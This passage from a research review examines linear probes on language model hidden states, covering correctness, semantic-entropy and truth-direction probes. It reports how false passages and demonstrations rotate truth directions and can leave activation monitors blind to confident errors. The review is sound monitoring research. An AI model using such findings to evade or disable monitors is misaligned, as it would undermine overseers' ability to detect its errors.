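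The probe reads the hidden state at the line break after the answer. Because Gemma processes text from left to right, that state can't depend on the later request to check the answer. The probe's main target is Gemma's verdict on the answer, not whether the answer is correct. At layer 30 of 62, its AUROC for the verdict was 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a regression on the answer's log-probability, stated confidence and correctness. Among wrong answers only, the figures were 0.958 and 0.715. Log-probability alone predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject no better than chance (0.481).

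The hidden state therefore contains more information about the coming verdict than the output does, but not necessarily more about the truth. One of the tests does concern correctness. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, about a third of them to the right one. A probe trained to predict which changes would succeed reached an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the output measures combined. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding figures over its wrong first answers were 0.774 and 0.568. These gaps suggest that the hidden state has some information about the right answer that the output doesn't reveal, although 0.614 is a weak result.

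Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on correctness itself. Their models wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, and the probe read the last token of each solution. For Qwen2.5-3B on 200 held-out problems, the results were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled solutions | 0.823 |
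| P(True) | 0.721 |
| Log-probability of the solution | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 |

This was their best case. The other four models with held-out results scored between 0.724 and 0.852.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports the largest gap between probes and measures of output uncertainty, using arithmetic problems with wrong intermediate results inserted. The probes separated clean contexts from corrupted ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, while the best measure of output uncertainty reached only 0.57 to 0.69. However, these probes detect an error in the context, which need not lead to a wrong answer.

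Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They used this direction to choose among answer options, without demonstrations in the prompt. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than using output probabilities on science and general-knowledge questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the gain was 38 to 52 points.

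The output baseline scored each option separately, by the average log-probability of its words after the question. This penalizes correct options with unusual wording. The model's own choice among lettered options would probably be a harder baseline to beat. The direction also failed to help with answers that the model wrote freely. When it was used to choose among five generated answers to each trivia question, 35.3% of the chosen answers were right, compared with 36.0% when the model gave its most probable answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the difference in format between these answers and the short ones they used to find the direction.

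### Evidence that probes add little

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, directly measured how much a probe adds to error detection. They first trained a detector on what an outside observer could use: the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities, and agreement among repeated samples. Then they added a hidden-state probe's score. In one task, models had to recall the catalog identifier of a cybersecurity weakness or attack technique from its description, and an identifier that didn't exist counted as an error. In the other, models answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors.

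| Model and task | Outside information | Hidden state alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 |

On the recall task, Qwen's hidden state scores 0.94 at detecting errors but adds less than 0.002 to the outside information. The identifier alone scores 0.983, presumably because models repeatedly make up the same false identifiers. On multiple choice, the hidden state alone outperforms all the outside information combined and adds 0.03 to 0.06 to it. Part of Llama's gain came from an incomplete baseline. When Li and colleagues added the explanation that Llama wrote alongside its chosen letter to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

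A probe can also succeed by recognizing hard questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a correctness probe with predictors that use only features of the prompt. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate across all questions, a difference within the noise, and 2.5 points less accurate on questions about obscure subjects.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests models that run their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Adding hidden states to a baseline that included question features raised AUROC by about 0.05. An earlier analysis found a gain of 0.153 over log-probabilities alone, but it also used a different rule for extracting the model's answer.

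### Why the studies disagree

Kale found that probes on five open models beat the models' stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.15 AUROC. That baseline was easy to beat, because the confidence these models stated before answering had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.61. The comparison doesn't test whether a probe would beat the answer's probability.

The choice of target matters at least as much. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that whether to refuse a question or make up an answer is the model's own decision, so its late hidden states must encode it. Correctness depends on the world as well as the answer, so the model need not represent it at all. The verdict that Kumaran and colleagues predict is also the model's own decision, so their AUROC of 0.986 is compatible with almost no gain in predicting correctness elsewhere.

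Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish two kinds of hallucination (fluent but false output). Hallucinations that draw on what the model has learned about the subject produce hidden states that largely overlap with those of factual answers, and standard detectors fail on them. Those that don't draw on this knowledge form separate clusters that are easy to detect. A probe's average score therefore depends on the proportion of each kind in the test.

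In tests by Li and colleagues, a probe adds between almost nothing and 0.06 AUROC to a strong baseline. It seems to help most where the output probability is misleading, as on TruthfulQA. A probe might also be especially helpful when the context is misleading, but only if that context doesn't make the probe's predictions misleading too.

### Diagnosing errors without correcting them

Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of using a probe that detects errors to help the model fix them, with little success. In one, they generated twelve solutions to each problem with Qwen2.5-3B and kept the one with the lowest predicted chance of error. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the twelve solutions was right for 88% of the problems, so the selected solution was often wrong even when a correct one was available.

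The probe here has to rank solutions to the same problem. It can fail at this even with an AUROC of 0.953, because that figure compares solutions to different problems. On problems with both right and wrong solutions, the 3B model's average error score was 0.278 for right solutions and 0.481 for wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averages barely differed, at 0.454 and 0.502.

Changing the hidden states didn't help much either. Subtracting the probe's direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 3 points in the 3B model and 4 points in the 7B model, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6 points. Asking the models to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points. When Yuan and colleagues replaced half of the hidden state in a wrong solution with the state from a right one, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero.

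They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The replacement experiment is weak evidence for this, because mixing incompatible states could break the model whatever role the signal normally plays. In the same tests, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, although few problems had both right and wrong solutions. The evidence shows that these methods don't reliably correct errors, but it leaves open whether the signal has any causal role.

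In Gemma, the signal plays a causal role in how the model judges its own answers. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages, the model could barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, only at layer 30, recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring the states of some later tokens recovered none of it, even though probes could also decode the verdict from those states.

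The signal at the line break therefore helps cause the verdict, and the verdict is closely tied to whether the model revises its answer. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. But a model can detect that an answer is wrong without having a better one. Roughly two thirds of Gemma's changes led to another wrong answer, and its overall accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 79.2%.

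An activation monitor only has to detect errors, not correct them, but its readings must remain valid when the context changes.

### Helpful passages and the training of uncertainty probes

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that they know the answer to a question, without reference to any proposed answer. The estimate rose when the prompt contained relevant source material or hints for solving a math word problem. This was the right direction, because both make a correct answer more likely.

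Semantic entropy probes can be frozen and tested in the same situation. To train one, Kossen and colleagues have the model answer a question and store one hidden state, either from the last token of the prompt or from the end of the answer. They then sample ten more answers and group them by meaning, putting two answers together if a separate language model classifies each as implying the other. They calculate the entropy from each group's share of the ten answers.

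If seven of ten answers mean "Paris", two "Lyon" and one "Naples", the entropy is 0.80 with natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Kossen and colleagues divide the questions into high and low entropy at the cutoff that makes the values within each group most alike. They then train a logistic regression probe to predict the group from the stored hidden state. The trained probe needs only one run of the model instead of ten extra answers.

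Their probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. Some of the highest values came from a biomedical set with many yes-or-no questions. Such questions allow few answers, so a probe can score well by recognizing the question type. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also recovered semantic-entropy labels from a small Qwen model's hidden states, with better results in deeper layers.

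Uncertainty probes transferred to new tasks better than correctness probes. When Kossen and colleagues left a task out of training, the uncertainty probes detected wrong answers on it better, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC depending on the model. The two types of probe performed similarly on tasks included in training. One explanation the researchers suggest is that uncertainty is a property of the model, so it is easier to read from the model's hidden states than correctness, which depends on external facts.

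They had trained their Llama-2-7B probe on trivia questions without supporting passages. When they then added a passage that made the answer easy to find, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. With natural logarithms, this is like going from about six equally common meanings to fewer than two. The frozen probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell.

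This is good evidence that an uncertainty probe can follow a real change in uncertainty under a kind of prompt it never saw in training. A comparison with an irrelevant passage would make the evidence stronger, since the probe could be reacting partly to the extra text. The test also doesn't show whether the probe tracks uncertainty or error, because the passage reduced both. If a false passage led the model to give the same wrong answer every time, an uncertainty probe that worked correctly would show low uncertainty.

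### False passages and confident errors

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested how false passages affect models' answers and uncertainty. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which often requires combining several facts, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Both datasets include supporting passages, which GPT-4.1 mini rewrote to contain plausible but false information that pointed to a wrong answer.

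Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each question without a passage, with the true passage and with the falsified one. Each model sampled 15 answers per question in each condition, and GPT-4.1 mini compared every answer with the reference. A question counted as mostly right if more than 60% of the answers were correct, and as mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

Without a passage, the share of correct answers varied widely between questions. It was often close to 100% with the true passage and close to zero with the falsified one. In one example, Qwen answered "Joe Biden" when asked for the US president. After reading that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump", with higher logits than for its earlier answer.

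Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty from the K highest logits at each token:

uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

Here aₖ is the k-th highest logit. They averaged the lowest token values in each answer, where the model was most certain, and looked at questions whose outcome had changed. When the true passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, uncertainty fell, most clearly for Qwen and Gemma. When the falsified passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, uncertainty stayed low or fell, though ideally it should have risen. The effect was strongest in Gemma, while Fanar's average changed only modestly. A separate run with gpt-oss-20B repeated the analysis on Natural Questions.

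This uncertainty measure is different from output confidence. For two tokens with logits of 20 and 18, the formula gives 2/(21 + 19) = 0.050. If both logits rise by 10, it gives 2/(31 + 29) = 0.033, although the softmax probabilities are the same. A false passage could therefore lower the measured uncertainty just by raising all the top logits. This objection applies less to the sampled answers. When nearly all 15 are wrong, the passage has clearly changed the model's output, regardless of the measured uncertainty.

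The result also depends on which questions were selected. Zhou and colleagues looked only at questions where the falsified passage turned the model's answers from mostly right to mostly wrong. Uncertainty may well have risen on questions where the model kept answering correctly or gave mixed answers. But the selected questions are the dangerous ones for a monitor, because low uncertainty on them makes wrong answers look reliable.

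The experiments with correctness probes use other questions, drawn from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and mathematics, and don't compare true and falsified passages. The table shows the AUROC of the best of three output-based scores (log-probability, P(True) and a score built from the uncertainty measure), followed by the AUROC of a probe on the average hidden state of several selected tokens.

| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
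|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | 0.597, 0.734 | 0.774, 0.765 | 0.757, 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.642, 0.761 | 0.774, 0.786 | 0.664, 0.699 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.598, 0.733 | 0.806, 0.818 | 0.791, 0.786 |

The probe improves on the best output score by 0.12 to 0.14 on TruthfulQA but makes almost no difference on TriviaQA. Armstrong and colleagues also found their largest gains on TruthfulQA, which fits the idea that probes help most when a model assigns a high probability to a falsehood. Probes on other tokens sometimes did better. For example, a probe on the last token of Qwen's answers reached 0.794 on TruthfulQA and 0.812 on TriviaQA.

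A probe may not catch the errors that false passages cause, and combining the two halves of the study does not show that it would. In TruthfulQA, the falsehood comes from training, and the model may also have learned the truth. By contrast, a falsified passage supplies its own evidence, which can change the hidden states that the probe reads. A correctness probe trained without passages might then score an answer as correct because it agrees with the passage. Applying a frozen probe to the same questions with true and with falsified passages would test this.

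### Wrong steps in the context

The arithmetic problems in Goel and colleagues' work are closer to mislabeled demonstrations, because the context contains worked steps with wrong results. Each problem takes two to four steps, and the prompt includes an earlier step already completed. In the corrupted version, that step's result is wrong in one of five ways, such as being one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The probe is used to distinguish the corrupted version from the clean one.

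Detection AUROCs stayed within 0.003 of the original ones when the test problems were entirely new to the probe. They also stayed above 0.91 for types of error absent from its training data, so the probe must be detecting something the different errors have in common. This may not be the result of an arithmetic check, since detection improved by about 0.4 AUROC in the first layer alone, which seems early for a model to have recalculated the result. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that features such as digits, units and length partly reveal which contexts are corrupted.

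The models' outputs gave almost no sign of the problem. Without the reasoning mode, no model hedged in any of its 258 answers. When asked for a confidence score, models mostly gave one of the two extremes, and their error rates were about the same at both.

The same probe could not predict which corrupted contexts would cause a failure (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). Goel and colleagues take this to mean that detecting corruption and predicting failure are separate abilities, but they trained the probe only to detect corruption and applied it unchanged to failures. A probe trained on failures might do better.

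Their definition of failure is also narrow, since a problem counts only if the model gets it wrong after the corrupted step and right after the clean one. Outside the reasoning mode, the models solved 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so most non-failures were also wrong answers. Even a perfect correctness probe would therefore score poorly on this target. The near-chance results show that detecting corrupted context is a poor way to predict whether it will cause a failure, but they are not evidence that hidden states lack information about whether the answer is right.

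The result of removing the wrong step and having the model regenerate it supports the same conclusion. The share of problems that triggered the probe fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve.

None of these experiments tested the uncertainty and correctness probes on prompts with mislabeled demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues did use demonstrations to elicit short answers, so their probes were trained on hidden states influenced by demonstrations, but they didn't vary the labels. The arithmetic results make it plausible that a probe could detect false demonstrations, at least when each is recognizably wrong by itself, such as an incorrect sum. Swapped sentiment labels might be detectable too, since each contradicts the ordinary meaning of its review. But the probe would detect the swap whether the model went on to copy it or ignored it.

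## Experiments on how context moves and rotates truth directions

Detecting an error somewhere in a prompt differs from judging the statement or answer that follows it. A frozen probe works for judging what follows only if true and false statements stay separated along the direction it learned, whatever text comes before them. Several experiments measure how much the direction separating true from false statements changes with context. Most add passages or premises to the prompt, and three use demonstrations.

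The simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones. This method produced the weights of the two-entry probe above, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses it too.

### The angle and length of a truth vector

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measure how this kind of difference changes when they add a passage. They write four prompts for each statement. Two ask the model to support the statement, with and without a relevant passage, and two ask it to refute the statement. Supporting a true statement counts as a true completion, and so does refuting a false one. They read the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and compute a truth vector for each statement:

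v = h(true completion) − h(false completion)

With vₙ for the vector without the passage and v꜀ for the vector with it, the two measures are

angle θ = arccos[ (v꜀ · vₙ) / (‖v꜀‖ ‖vₙ‖) ]

relative magnitude = ‖v꜀‖² / ‖vₙ‖²

An angle of 0° means the passage left the direction unchanged, and 90° means neither vector has a component along the other. A relative magnitude above 1 means the passage moved the true and false states further apart. Because the formula squares the lengths, a value of 1.21 corresponds to a vector that is 10% longer.

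Suppose the true and false states lie at (3, 1) and (1, 2) without the passage, and at (5, 3) and (2, 2) with it. Then vₙ = (2, −1) and v꜀ = (3, 1). Their dot product is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 and their lengths are √5 and √10, so the cosine is 5/√50, or 0.71, and the angle is 45°. The relative magnitude is 10/5 = 2. Movement that both states share cancels in the subtraction, so it affects neither measure.

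Adarsh and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. They used eight data subsets of 500 to 1,736 statements each. Three contain fact-checked claims about geography, politics and science, one contains claims about films, and two contain claims about whether proposed laws are relevant to companies. The last two contain general-knowledge claims, with passages that agree with what a model should already know in one subset and contradict it in the other. The creators of these passages had larger models in mind, so the models tested here may not have known all the facts.

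In the early layers, the vectors with and without a passage were nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually are too, so this is not evidence of a shared direction. The angle then fell sharply, though never to zero. In Llama and Mistral, it began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest between layers 20 and 25. In later layers, it stayed roughly level for most subsets, but for political claims and contradicting passages it grew again in every model except SmolLM.

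Contradicting passages consistently turned the vector further than agreeing ones. To see how much of the turn comes from adding any text, Adarsh and colleagues also used five kinds of irrelevant context: random characters, random words, grammatical but meaningless text, unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs and passages that belonged to other statements. The table shows how many degrees further the relevant passage turned the vector in the final layer than irrelevant context did. Each range covers the five comparisons.

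| Model | Contradicting passages | Agreeing passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 |

In the two larger models, contradiction clearly increased the rotation. An agreeing passage often rotated the vector less than irrelevant text did, so much of the rotation does not depend on the passage's content.

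Passages usually lengthened the vector too, with the largest increases in the middle layers. In the final layer, the relative magnitude ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 in Llama but from 0.85 to 1.18 in Mistral, where some passages brought the true and false states closer together.

These angles and magnitudes measure how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. Their formulas limit what we can learn from them about truth. For a single statement, v is the state for supporting it minus the state for refuting it, with the sign flipped if the statement is false. That sign is the same with and without the passage, so it cancels in both measures. Reversing every truth label in the data would therefore leave all the angles and magnitudes unchanged.

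This difference may overlap with truth. The same hidden states do contain information about truth, since Adarsh and colleagues trained probes on them that separated true from false with reasonable accuracy. They also report that steering along the vectors reliably flips the model's output, although they still describe the analysis as correlational in their limitations. A vector that encoded only "support" versus "refute" would presumably flip the output too.

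The geometric changes did not reliably follow changes in output probability. Adarsh and colleagues decoded the gap between the probabilities of "True" and "False" at each layer and calculated how much the passage changed it. This change correlated only weakly with the angle in all four models. Its correlation with relative magnitude reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle layers, but only for some subsets. A stable output probability is therefore poor evidence that the direction has not moved.

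### Relevant and irrelevant premises

Schouten and colleagues look at the probe's reading instead of the angle. They place a premise before a hypothesis and label each as correct or incorrect. For example, the premise might describe a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis might be "The children are wet". The probe gives the hypothesis a probability p(h) when it stands alone and p(h; q) when the premise q comes first. The difference is the premise effect:

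premise effect = p(h; q) − p(h)

It should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if it contradicts it. Two error scores compare this effect with the response to text that should make no difference:

E1 = |p(h; scrambled premise) − p(h)| / |premise effect|

E2 = |p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)| / |premise effect|

A scrambled premise consists of random characters. If the relevant premise raises the reading from 0.50 to 0.70 and an unrelated one lowers it to 0.40, E2 is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. The ideal score is 0, and a score of 1 means the irrelevant text moves the reading as much as the relevant premise does.

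The table shows results for difference-of-means probes on Llama-2-7B, using school science questions. The first three columns of numbers give the average readings for the hypothesis.

| Probe's training data | Supporting premise | No premise | Contradicting premise | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| With premises | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

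The first row shows a frozen probe applied to a new kind of context, since its training data contained no premises. Its average readings still move in the right direction, but unrelated premises move its readings about four fifths as much as relevant ones. This kind of probe did worse on the picture descriptions, with an E1 of 0.99 and an E2 of 1.10. The error scores ignore the direction of the change, so irrelevant text could raise some readings and lower others, which would distort the ranking without affecting the average.

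Including premises in the training data reduced both errors but didn't remove them. Training a monitor on varied contexts would probably also reduce these errors without removing them.

Schouten and colleagues also labeled the premises "incorrect" to see whether the model would rely on that label or on its own assessment of the premise. Of the two versions of OLMo-7B they compared, the instruction-tuned one responded more to the label in the later layers. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when those assertions conflict with its own assessment. If this extends to demonstrations, which is an inference, a tuned model might be more likely to treat a wrong label as correct.

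They then tested whether the direction plays a causal role. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they took premises labeled correct and moved the hidden states at the label and the following period backward along the truth direction, by the distance between the average true and false states. This lowered the probe's reading for supported hypotheses by at most about ten percentage points and raised it for contradicted ones.

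So the position of a premise along this direction affects where the model places a later, related statement. The effect is modest, and it was measured with the same kind of probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

### A shift and a rotation under demonstrations

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) varied the number of demonstrations, although they probed for the model's representation of a map rather than of truth. They assigned a fruit to each point of a small grid and gave the model a random walk over it, written as a list of 48 to 80 fruits. A few example pairs then showed the task, which was to name the fruit two steps to the right. Each demonstration was a complete problem of this kind with the fruits in different places. The researchers put 0 to 32 demonstrations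 before a fixed final problem. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in all three Qwen3 models they studied most closely, which have 4 to 14 billion parameters.

For most grids, the probe projects each fruit's hidden state onto a plane and predicts that two fruits are neighbors if their projections are close together. Refitted probes did about equally well with any number of demonstrations. Frozen probes did worse the further the number was from the one in their training data, and probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. The model therefore encoded the map at every number of demonstrations, but in directions that depended on that number. This matches the case in the invented table above where the information moved to another direction.

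Matsutani and colleagues also measured how far the hidden states move as a group. What they call the shot vector is

s = average h with demonstrations − average h without them

taken over the same fruits in the same walk. It was nearly at right angles to the plane that the probe reads.

A shift like this can't by itself make the frozen probe fail, because the probe uses only the distances between fruits, which stay the same when all the fruits move together. The right angle is also unsurprising, because a random direction in the smallest model's 2,560 dimensions typically makes an angle of about 88° with any given plane. The failure of the frozen probes and the falling overlap between the planes found with different numbers of demonstrations are better evidence for a rotation. Matsutani and colleagues also rely on these results and treat the shot vector only as a measure of displacement.

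To test whether the model uses the map, the researchers erased the probe's plane from the hidden states and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. From 0 to 16 demonstrations, the damage from erasing the plane grew relative to the damage from erasing random directions in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. They conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on the map.

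The separate figures make this less clear. For the smallest model on the four-by-four grid, erasing the map lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.117 without demonstrations and by 0.106 with sixteen. The damage from random erasure fell from 0.221 to 0.052. The relative effect therefore grew because demonstrations made random erasure less harmful, while erasing the map did about as much damage as before. Whether this means the model used the map more depends on how good a baseline random erasure is.

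These demonstrations had correct answers. In a separate test, Matsutani and colleagues replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random fruits, and accuracy dropped substantially. That test measured accuracy, not probe readings, so it doesn't show whether wrong answers rotate the map differently from right ones.

### Hidden states regroup around the demonstrated labels

In ordinary classification, the demonstrations define the classes. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) derived the labels from the model's own hidden states to remove their familiar meaning. They computed the states for a set of sentences, chose an axis through them, and labeled each sentence by which side it fell on. The model then saw up to several hundred labeled sentences and had to predict the label of the next one.

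One axis followed the dataset's original labels, such as whether an action is morally acceptable. The others were principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters learned the labels well when the axis was the original one or an early component. They learned them much less well when it was the 32nd, 128th or 512th component, along which the states vary little.

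When learning succeeded, the final-layer states of each class became more compact and occupied fewer dimensions, and the separation between classes grew relative to the spread within them. With the weak components, these measures hardly changed. Across all conditions, accuracy correlated with the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.71 and with the number of dimensions at −0.87.

Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable, because the model computes its answer from the final layer and accurate labels require some separation there. The figures also pool short and long prompts, and both accuracy and geometry change as examples are added. The figures are therefore weak evidence that better geometry causes better learning.

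Xiong and colleagues also compared six simple learning rules applied to the same hidden states. The rule that best predicted the models' answers averages the hidden states for each class and chooses the class with the nearer average. With two classes, this amounts to measuring position along the difference between the two averages, which is how Schouten and colleagues find a truth direction. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, however, the direction separates whatever labels the demonstrations prescribe.

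When the film review labels are swapped, the final layer might therefore acquire a strong direction that separates inputs labeled "Negative" from those labeled "Positive", with praise on the "Negative" side. A correctness probe reading this layer could pick up some of the new structure. This is an inference, because every label in the experiment followed the chosen rule and the researchers did not apply a truth probe.

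### Probes trained on plain facts

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* comes closest to testing misleading demonstrations, because it varies whether the demonstrations are correct and takes measurements with frozen truth probes. The researchers trained the probes on plain statements about six topics, such as "The salmon is a fish", then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it read questions with answers. The main test used 50 questions from each of 57 exam subjects and paired every question once with the right option and once with a wrong one. The prompt began with no demonstrations, five correct ones, or two correct ones followed by three wrong ones.

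The probes were generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones when the prompt contained demonstrations. The improvement was nearly the same whether all five demonstrations were right or three were wrong. The probes also worked on science and yes-or-no questions that came with a passage, and distinguished accurate from inaccurate summaries of news articles. They usually ranked exam answers better than probes trained on the exam questions did.

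Demonstrations improved calibration in only one case, on trivia questions with a support vector machine (another kind of linear classifier). In several of the tests with passages, calibration got worse even though ranking improved. This resembles the invented case where all scores shift but their ranking stays the same.

The result with wrong demonstrations is encouraging, but the test was mild. Three wrong answers to unrelated exam questions don't form a rule that the model could adopt, unlike consistently swapped labels. Forty demonstrations might have a stronger effect than five. The researchers also supplied the exam answers that the probe evaluated. In use, a correctness probe has to evaluate an answer that the model chose, perhaps because the demonstrations misled it.

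The probes may also have been more robust because they read layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, counting from zero. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, Adarsh and colleagues found that truth vectors with and without a passage matched most closely near layer 15. Halawi and colleagues found that wrong demonstrations reduce accuracy mostly in later layers, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* notes that this agrees with its own result. A probe near the output might be less robust, but none of these studies tested this by freezing a truth probe at several layers and comparing right with wrong demonstrations.

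*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one dataset often fail when applied to another. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which means an angle of more than 60°, and transfer succeeded only between probes with similar directions. These comparisons change the whole task, but a monitor might face the same questions preceded by different text.

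Instructions can also improve transfer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on one set of arithmetic statements judged factual statements well without instructions, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25, but probes trained on another arithmetic set transferred weakly. When the prompt told the model to assess the truth of the statement, transfer from arithmetic to factual recall improved noticeably. Harder tasks remained a problem because the hidden states of true and false statements overlapped.

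### How a frozen probe survives a rotation

Frozen probes can work on questions with passages even though passages turn the truth vector. In the worked example, the passage turned the vector by 45°. The frozen probe, with weights (2, −1) and bias −2.5, gives the new true state (5, 3) a weighted sum of 4.5 and the new false state (2, 2) a weighted sum of −0.5. The scores are 0.99 and 0.38, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. The gap between the sums is 5, the same as without the passage, because the vector's growth in length offset the turn.

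In general, the gap that the frozen probe sees is

w·v꜀ = ‖w‖ ‖v꜀‖ cos θ

where θ is now the angle between the probe's weights and the new truth vector. The gap stays positive at any angle below 90°, vanishes at 90°, and beyond that the reading reverses.

How well the probe ranks statements depends on the size of this gap relative to the spread of the scores. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, define the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) as the gap between the average weighted sums of the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the sums in each class follow a bell curve, then

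AUROC = Φ(SNR / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose for simplicity that the hidden states spread equally in every direction. A turn of θ away from the best direction then multiplies the SNR by cos θ. The table gives the resulting AUROC for two strengths of signal.

| Angle from the best direction | Best SNR of 4 | Best SNR of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
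| 60° | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 80° | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 85° | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the signal is strong, even a probe almost at right angles to the best direction can rank statements well. Ying and colleagues estimate a best SNR above 20 for all of their datasets. They made this estimate on the same data they used to fit the direction, so it is probably too high.

Real hidden states spread very unequally. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) estimates that its data effectively vary in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The remaining weights of a probe can point almost anywhere without affecting its scores, but they still count in an ordinary angle. The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the data vary along it:

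cos_Σ(w, u) = wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw · uᵀΣu)

Here w and u are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data, which records the variance in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the data have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, an angle of 143°, which suggests that the probes contradict each other. The Mahalanobis cosine is 99.91/100.09, or 0.998. The two probes rank the data almost identically because their weights differ only on the second dimension, where the data barely vary.

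This correction makes a large difference on real data. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten truth datasets in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on the others. The Mahalanobis cosine between a frozen probe and one trained on the new data explained 98% of the variance in the frozen probe's AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 44%. On general classification tasks, the figures were 94% and 6%. For difference-of-means probes, the Mahalanobis cosine explained only 79%.

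Adarsh and colleagues report ordinary angles, which don't measure how much worse a frozen probe would perform. Their averages may also overstate the turn, because each statement's vector contains components peculiar to that statement. Averaging the vectors before measuring the angle would tend to cancel these components. The probe failures in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* are better evidence of a practical problem, because the researchers tested the probes as well as measuring their angles.

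An operator can use the Mahalanobis cosine to detect that a particular context has disabled a monitor only if they already have a probe trained in that context. Training that probe requires graded examples, which the operator could use to test the frozen probe directly or replace it.

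## When a truth probe reverses, and whether the truth is still encoded

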